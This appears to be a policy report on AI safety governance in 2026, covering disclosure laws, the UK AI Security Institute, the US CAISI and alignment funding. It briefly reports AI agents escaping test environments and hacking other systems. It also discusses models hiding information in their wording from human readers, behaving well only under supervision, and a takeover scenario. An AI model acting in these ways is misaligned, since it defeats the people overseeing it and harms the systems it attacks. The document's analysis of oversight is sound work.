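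In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high risk for cyberattacks, and its published safety framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment at that level. The company answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. The Midas Project would have found it much harder to challenge the release if the framework had been secret. But the dispute soon became about the meaning of a requirement that OpenAI had written itself.

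European enforcement may soon face its first big test. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. This is the best evidence so far for the defenders' argument, because regulators would be acting on what companies revealed. It is unclear how much the companies would have disclosed without a legal duty.

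The case could also expose a gap in the law. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Act applies least to models that companies have built but not yet released, even though these may be the most capable. SB 53 addresses this risk more directly by requiring companies to assess their internal use of models.

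Charbel-Raphaël doubts that the Commission will impose meaningful penalties even on companies that plainly break the rules. He compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and has had very little strong enforcement. The Commission issued its first fine under that law, €120 million against the social network X, more than two years after the largest platforms had to start complying. At that pace, a penalty for something an AI system did in 2026 might come when the system was already several generations old.

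On balance the disclosure laws seem worth having, mainly because they are cheap and make incidents harder to hide. They would be stronger if every company had to report the same facts in the same form, so outsiders could compare companies and see whether incidents were becoming more common. But none of the laws shows whether a model is aligned, because a company can only report deception it has noticed.

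### How the laws passed

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are partial counterexamples to the claim in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* that politicians act only under electoral pressure, since hardly any voters were demanding safety frameworks. Polls showed broad support for regulating AI, which made the bills safer to vote for, but they survived because a few legislators persisted in pushing them. In California, Wiener introduced SB 53 after the governor vetoed his first bill. In New York, the main sponsors were Andrew Gounardes in the senate and Alex Bores, a former software engineer, in the assembly.

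Advocacy groups such as Encode, which began as a youth organisation, helped with the Californian bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53 outright. This fits Jacobs's condition that well-organised groups find the plan acceptable, as SB 53 required companies to do little more than the leading ones already said they did.

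Parts of the industry then campaigned against legislators who backed such laws. Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by investors and AI executives, named Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Transformer reported in 2026 that the network had disclosed raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that such well-funded groups struggled to turn their spending into victories that November.

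PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned for a hard line on data centres. This does not mean that voters rewarded them for caring about alignment. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had already abandoned his promise to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" and said it would stop issuing permits. Politicians can change their minds about AI quickly when an election approaches, at least on an issue as visible to voters as data centres.

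Forty members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Growth from five to 40 over roughly three and a half years means the number doubled about every 14 months on average, so the 5.5-month doubling time given in Charbel-Raphaël's post cannot hold for the whole period. Discussing the subject also doesn't commit members to anything. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, are among the few who have gone further. Their AI Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to have advanced systems tested for loss of control and scheming before release.

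A small campaign can sometimes influence lawmakers. According to the same post, one employee of the advocacy group ControlAI formed a cross-party group of Canadian members of parliament who signed a public statement, which led to a series of hearings on the risks of superintelligence. Hearings are easier for politicians to support than laws, but they are one way for lawmakers to consider an abstract risk before it causes an accident.

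### The fight over federal preemption

Preemption means replacing state rules with national ones, or forbidding states to make their own. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states could keep passing and enforcing AI laws unless a court or Congress stopped them.

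New York was still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act in November 2026, when it opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The companies fairly complain that fifty sets of rules would be costly, although the three main state laws are so similar that one framework could probably meet most of their requirements. The public would lose little under a national law with the same duties, but a law that overrode the state laws without replacing them would repeat what Congress did with derivatives in 2000. The Democrats' victory in November makes that less likely in the next Congress, though some of them may also prefer a single national rule.

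## Government institutes for AI safety in Britain and the United States

Disclosure laws leave governments dependent on what companies choose to test, but the British and American governments also employ their own specialists to study the most capable AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and funds alignment research. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and works on testing standards. The two institutes have similar tasks and began in the same month under elected governments, so comparing them helps to show whether a limitation is common to democracies or results from one government's decisions.

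### Two institutes that began together

Britain announced its institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Michelle Donelan, a Conservative minister, introduced the founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The Biden administration announced an American counterpart at the same time and placed it in NIST, the agency that ran the encryption contest.

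Both began as AI Safety Institutes, and both governments later dropped the word "safety". Kyle (2025), then Labour's technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that "security" better reflected the British institute's focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The American institute became CAISI that June. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*).

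| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million ($88 million) | $10 million, plus about $5 million in 2026 from a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Power to demand a model for testing | None | None |
| Reports on the models it tests | Still publishes | Stopped in June 2026 |

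The figure for AISI's budget comes from Mint, which also reports that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, presumably for several years. CAISI received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a lower ratio, almost six to one, because it includes half of a $10 million loan that CAISI can spend over two years.

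The gap is likely to grow. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI but did not specify how many years the money has to last.

### Testing without legal powers

AISI depends on companies for access to their models. A 2024 parliamentary report, described in Rowe's *MPs on AI*, found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit. Access later improved. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

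This is good evidence that a government body can find things a company has missed, since the companies themselves published the findings. But while a tester can prove that a vulnerability exists by exploiting it, nobody can prove in the same way that a model has no hidden goals.

In 2026 AISI also lost access for a time because the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest American models. By 12 October AISI was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Britain's testing therefore depends on the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of the companies.

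British ministers could at least have given AISI legal powers over companies that operate in Britain. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised to impose requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Twenty months later there was still no bill (Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*). In September 2026 Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. A member of the House of Lords had asked in October 2025 whether AISI would get binding powers, and the minister answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

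In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plan contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the British plan.

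AISI's influence comes mostly from its closeness to ministers. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In late November, its directors wrote to Prime Minister Burnham about the growing risks. Burnham asked them to publish the letter and warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI and to seek an international agreement through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. These are only promises so far, but they show a head of government acting on an abstract risk because official experts explained it.

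The same closeness makes AISI less independent than a regulator or a university. Parliament has also had trouble reaching it. The chair of the Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

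In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. The institute's *Our priority research areas* calls for work on either of two problems: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to, and how to design a system that does not try to do anything dangerous.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, and the government announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other partners include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, an Australian government institute and two British public research funders. Only part of the £27 million is therefore public money, and the announcement does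 not give the public share.

AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out how it planned to choose:

1. Applicants describe the problem and their approach in up to 500 words, with a timeline, a short budget and their five most relevant earlier works.
2. Reviewers score each proposal on five criteria: whether it is relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team is likely to deliver it.
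3. Shortlisted teams spend four weeks improving their plans with a "research sponsor", a specialist assigned to help them.
4. A panel that excludes those sponsors assesses the full applications. Each funder may also score them by its own criteria.

More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 reached the shortlist and 60 won grants. An applicant's chance of winning a grant was about 7 percent at the start and 59 percent after making the shortlist, so reviewers rejected most applicants on the basis of the short first form. The original timetable gave reviewers one week for this first stage, but the awards came three months later than planned, and the first stage may have taken longer too.

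The project's expert advisory board has seven members. They include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, Shafi Goldwasser, who worked on the proof about hidden back doors in models, and the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The others are the computer scientists Zico Kolter and Andrea Lincoln, the psychologist Marcelo Mattar, and Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

Some of these advisers have interests in the outcome. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the grants, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Such interests are hard to avoid in a small field, and under the guidance the panel and the funders score applications, not the advisory board. But the guidance does not cover cases where an adviser's own organisation applies. It also allows funders to apply their own criteria, but OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice of projects,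 according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

### Three of the funded problems

LawZero is trying to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Ordinary language models learn from web pages that mix facts, opinions and lies. LawZero wants its system to track where each statement came from and how far to trust it. If a forum post claims that a bridge is unsafe, the system should learn only that somebody made the claim. One component proposes explanations and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce its incentive to deceive.

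The hard part is ensuring that the written reasoning is the reasoning the system uses. If the components learned to pass information through their choice of words, a person could read everything and still miss that information.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect behaviour. Part of their project concerns memory, because a developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which no employer can do with a person. An inspector who wants to know whether a system answers honestly could ask it the same question a hundred times, changing one detail each time and erasing its memory in between. The system could not then use its earlier answers to stay consistent, though it could still recognise a test by its wording. Erasing memory can also make a system less helpful, because it forgets its user's preferences. The project aims to work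 out such trade-offs in general.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on the training process. Models with very different internal numbers can make equally few errors in training. One such model might be honest while another might behave well only under supervision, and developers cannot predict which they will get.

Ordinary training is like a ball rolling through hills with friction. It comes to rest in a valley, but it is hard to predict which one. Silverstein and a colleague developed a method that works like a ball without friction. The ball never stops, and because its total energy stays the same, physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each region. The Stanford team wants to test the method on larger models and find out whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions. Even if the method can predict how often training ends in each valley, someone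 still has to find out which valleys contain aligned models.

AISI's accounts of all three projects describe aims but no findings, as expected for grants announced in February 2026. It is therefore still unknown whether the funding has led to any progress on alignment.

### Can experts judge alignment research?

The Alignment Project reasonably answers part of the LessWrong sceptic's objection that officials cannot judge alignment research. Specialists could tell whether a proposal was coherent, whether somebody had already done the work and whether the team had the right skills, so ministers did not have to compare theories of training.

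The specialists also did not have to agree on a single best approach. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when it set up the project, explained the idea behind it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks researchers have tried very little so far, and that strong mathematicians and computer scientists new to the subject might find useful definitions fairly quickly. If he is right, funding 60 different attempts can do some good even if most fail.

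Expert selection helps much less in deciding which attempts succeeded. AISI will have no test like those in the encryption contest for checking whether a method would keep a superintelligence under control. Expert judgement can fail, as it has in Irving's own field.

In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human who knows less than either picks the winner. Proponents hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with people arguing about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answer. Some dishonest debaters found they could win by giving an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake, then challenging the opponent to point to it.

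If an argument has 200 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step, an honest debater who has to guess where the mistake is has a 1 in 200 chance of exposing it. Irving says that nobody has a good solution to this problem. A panel reading a long theoretical proposal could face a similar problem, even if nobody intends to deceive it.

Irving also shares Yudkowsky's doubt about learning alignment by trial and error, and gives an example. Suppose each new superintelligent system has a 20 percent chance of being too weak to be useful and a 20 percent chance of taking over. A company can fix the first kind of failure but not the second. The chance of getting through five generations without a takeover would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The 20 percent figure is an illustration, not Irving's forecast, but the example shows why a funder cannot simply wait to see which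 method works.

AISI's criteria may also favour research that is easy to manage. In its guidance, AISI asks for "clear, tangible outputs", and it pays grantees after they report on milestones. This protects public money, but someone doing the kind of basic research Sarewitz and Nelson recommend, such as a mathematician searching for the right definition, may have nothing to report for a year.

### From AISI to Resolution

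For several years AISI hired researchers from the leading AI companies, which David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament would be very difficult for a government to do. Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When the interviewer described the AISI job as advising the government, Irving objected, "I was part of the government." So for a time, the officials in charge of alignment funding knew the subject about as well as anyone.

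In June 2026 Irving and two colleagues from AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, helped found Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how models develop during training. Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California, and expected more people from AISI's team to join.

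A month later Resolution announced a grant of up to $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It was the funder's largest technical AI safety grant ever, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs.

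Higher pay probably made recruitment easier. Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it cannot match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has told Congress that the American government struggles to recruit testers for the same reason.

But pay is not a full explanation, because people who mainly wanted money could have joined a company. In their launch post, the founders give other reasons for starting a large new organisation. It would bring theorists and engineers together and buy enough computing power to automate much of their research, and it might get access to the newest models more easily. They chose not to join an AI company because they "might need to yell" if they found alignment was too hard, and because they thought company research had narrowed to too few approaches. The post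 contains no criticism of AISI.

Speed was another attraction of private money. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, while the Alignment Project announced its awards more than five months after its deadline. The comparison is a little unfair, because AISI had to choose fairly among hundreds of applicants it did not know and account for public money, whereas a private donor can back people it already trusts.

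The British government could have afforded to compete. The £120 million it promised AISI in October is worth almost exactly as much as Resolution's whole grant, although it must also cover testing and other work. To keep such a team, a state would probably have needed to give it more freedom over pay, hiring and computing power, and ministers can change those rules.

The departure was a loss for the British state but perhaps not for alignment research. Irving's team and Timaeus had worked together while he was at AISI, and according to the launch post, that experience was a main reason they joined forces. Work in government thus helped produce an organisation several times larger than the team it came from. Resolution plans to publish most of its work, subject to checks for dangerous uses, and to give some of its money to other groups.

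Britain lost people who could choose and supervise research on its behalf. The government had promised a second round of Alignment Project grants for summer 2026. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as "unlikely", though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The site does not connect this with the departures, but they probably did not help, since the alignment team had run the fund. Resolution has no duty to advise British ministers and for now relies on a single donor.

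### CAISI in 2026

CAISI also has respected specialists. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that it lacks money, authority and influence instead. The events of 2026 largely support this:

- **April:** The administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company.
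- **May:** The Commerce Department deleted a web page about CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.
- **June:** The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.
- **August:** Members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.
- **October:** CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director.
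- **November:** Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders now reported informally to a White House office. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was standing in.

CAISI also had little influence on the year's biggest decisions about AI models. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. But Transformer describes the decision as a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the tests mattered little.

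Moving staff to the White House might give them more influence. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary, and some people quoted by ABC News thought it could bring CAISI prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. The move could have both effects. AISI benefits from its access to the prime minister, so closeness to power is not harmful in itself. Political supervision is more worrying when results are secret, because outsiders cannot then tell whether anyone has changed them.

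Congress could protect CAISI by writing it into law. At present another administration could redefine the office's tasks or close it without asking Congress. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would make the office permanent and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte thought it needed about $100 million but withdrew an amendment to that effect. House rules capped what the bill could authorise, according to Transformer, and Obernolte also said nobody could yet know the exact amount.

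The bill would add more to CAISI's stability than to its power, because CAISI would still depend on voluntary agreements. A separate draft, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have CAISI license independent auditors of AI models. Developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Most Democrats found the draft's clause overriding state laws too broad, which all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

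### Public and private money for alignment

Comparing funding figures in this field can mislead because they cover very different things. The Alignment Project's £27 million is only for alignment and control research, whereas most of AISI's and CAISI's budgets pay for other work, such as testing AI models for cyberattack skills. Private grants vary too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces money for one safety nonprofit, whose plans include fellowships, workshops and policy research.

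| Source of money | Amount | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million ($36 million) | One round of research grants, paid for by governments, companies and philanthropies |
| AISI | £66 million ($88 million) a year | Testing and research on many risks, including some alignment work |
| CAISI | $15 million in 2026 | Testing and standards, including half of the two-year loan |
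| Resolution | $160 million | One alignment nonprofit over an unstated period, with $52 million conditional |
| FAR.AI | More than $30 million | One safety nonprofit, including events and policy work |

Even with these differences, one private donor has promised a single organisation more than four times what the Alignment Project gave to 60 teams. The unconditional part of that promise is three times what the project gave.

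Frontier developers do not publish what they spend on alignment, so no comparable figure exists for them. Such a figure would be hard to define, since the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions is both alignment work and product development. OpenAI's one well-known pledge, made in 2023, was to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on superintelligence. It disbanded the team the next year.

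Companies' gifts to governments are a rough guide to their priorities. HM Treasury reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million. The difference between the two sums is large, though credits cost a company less than their listed price, and better defences against disease are also valuable.

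Public money could have a disproportionate effect if it pays for work that companies neglect. Irving says the big developers now express interest in theoretical alignment research but still do little of it. A government can also pay someone to look for proof that a company's plan will fail, which the company has less reason to do itself.

### Differences that follow from political choice

Britain and the United States both hold regular elections, and neither institute can pay its researchers what AI companies do. Yet Britain increased its institute's funding, while the United States kept its institute at $10 million for three years. Neither democracy nor a lack of expertise made it necessary to dismiss Burns or stop CAISI's reports. CAISI already employed people who understood the subject, and members of both parties in Congress wanted to spend more.

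A change of government is a more plausible excuse, because Trump inherited an institute that Biden had created, but a change of party need not disrupt this kind of work. In Britain, Conservatives founded AISI, and Labour kept it, renamed it and gave it more money. It has continued under a second Labour prime minister. Two countries are too few to show how often a change of party disrupts such work.

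Britain may find it easier to support a demanding testing institute because most of the companies it tests are American. A strict report harms the British economy less than the American one, and the industry has more at stake in Washington. This could explain part of the difference between the two institutes, though it reflects where the companies are, not how either country is governed.

Britain's lack of an AI law is also a choice, since ministers had promised one and several American states have passed theirs. The pay gap between government and AI companies is partly a choice too, because governments set their own salary rules, but no ministry is likely to match the shares that a fast-growing AI company gives its staff.

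The United States already has more power over AI developers than Britain does, because most of them are within its jurisdiction. It restricted exports of Mythos and Fable, which no British minister could have done. It made that decision with little help from its office for assessing such models.
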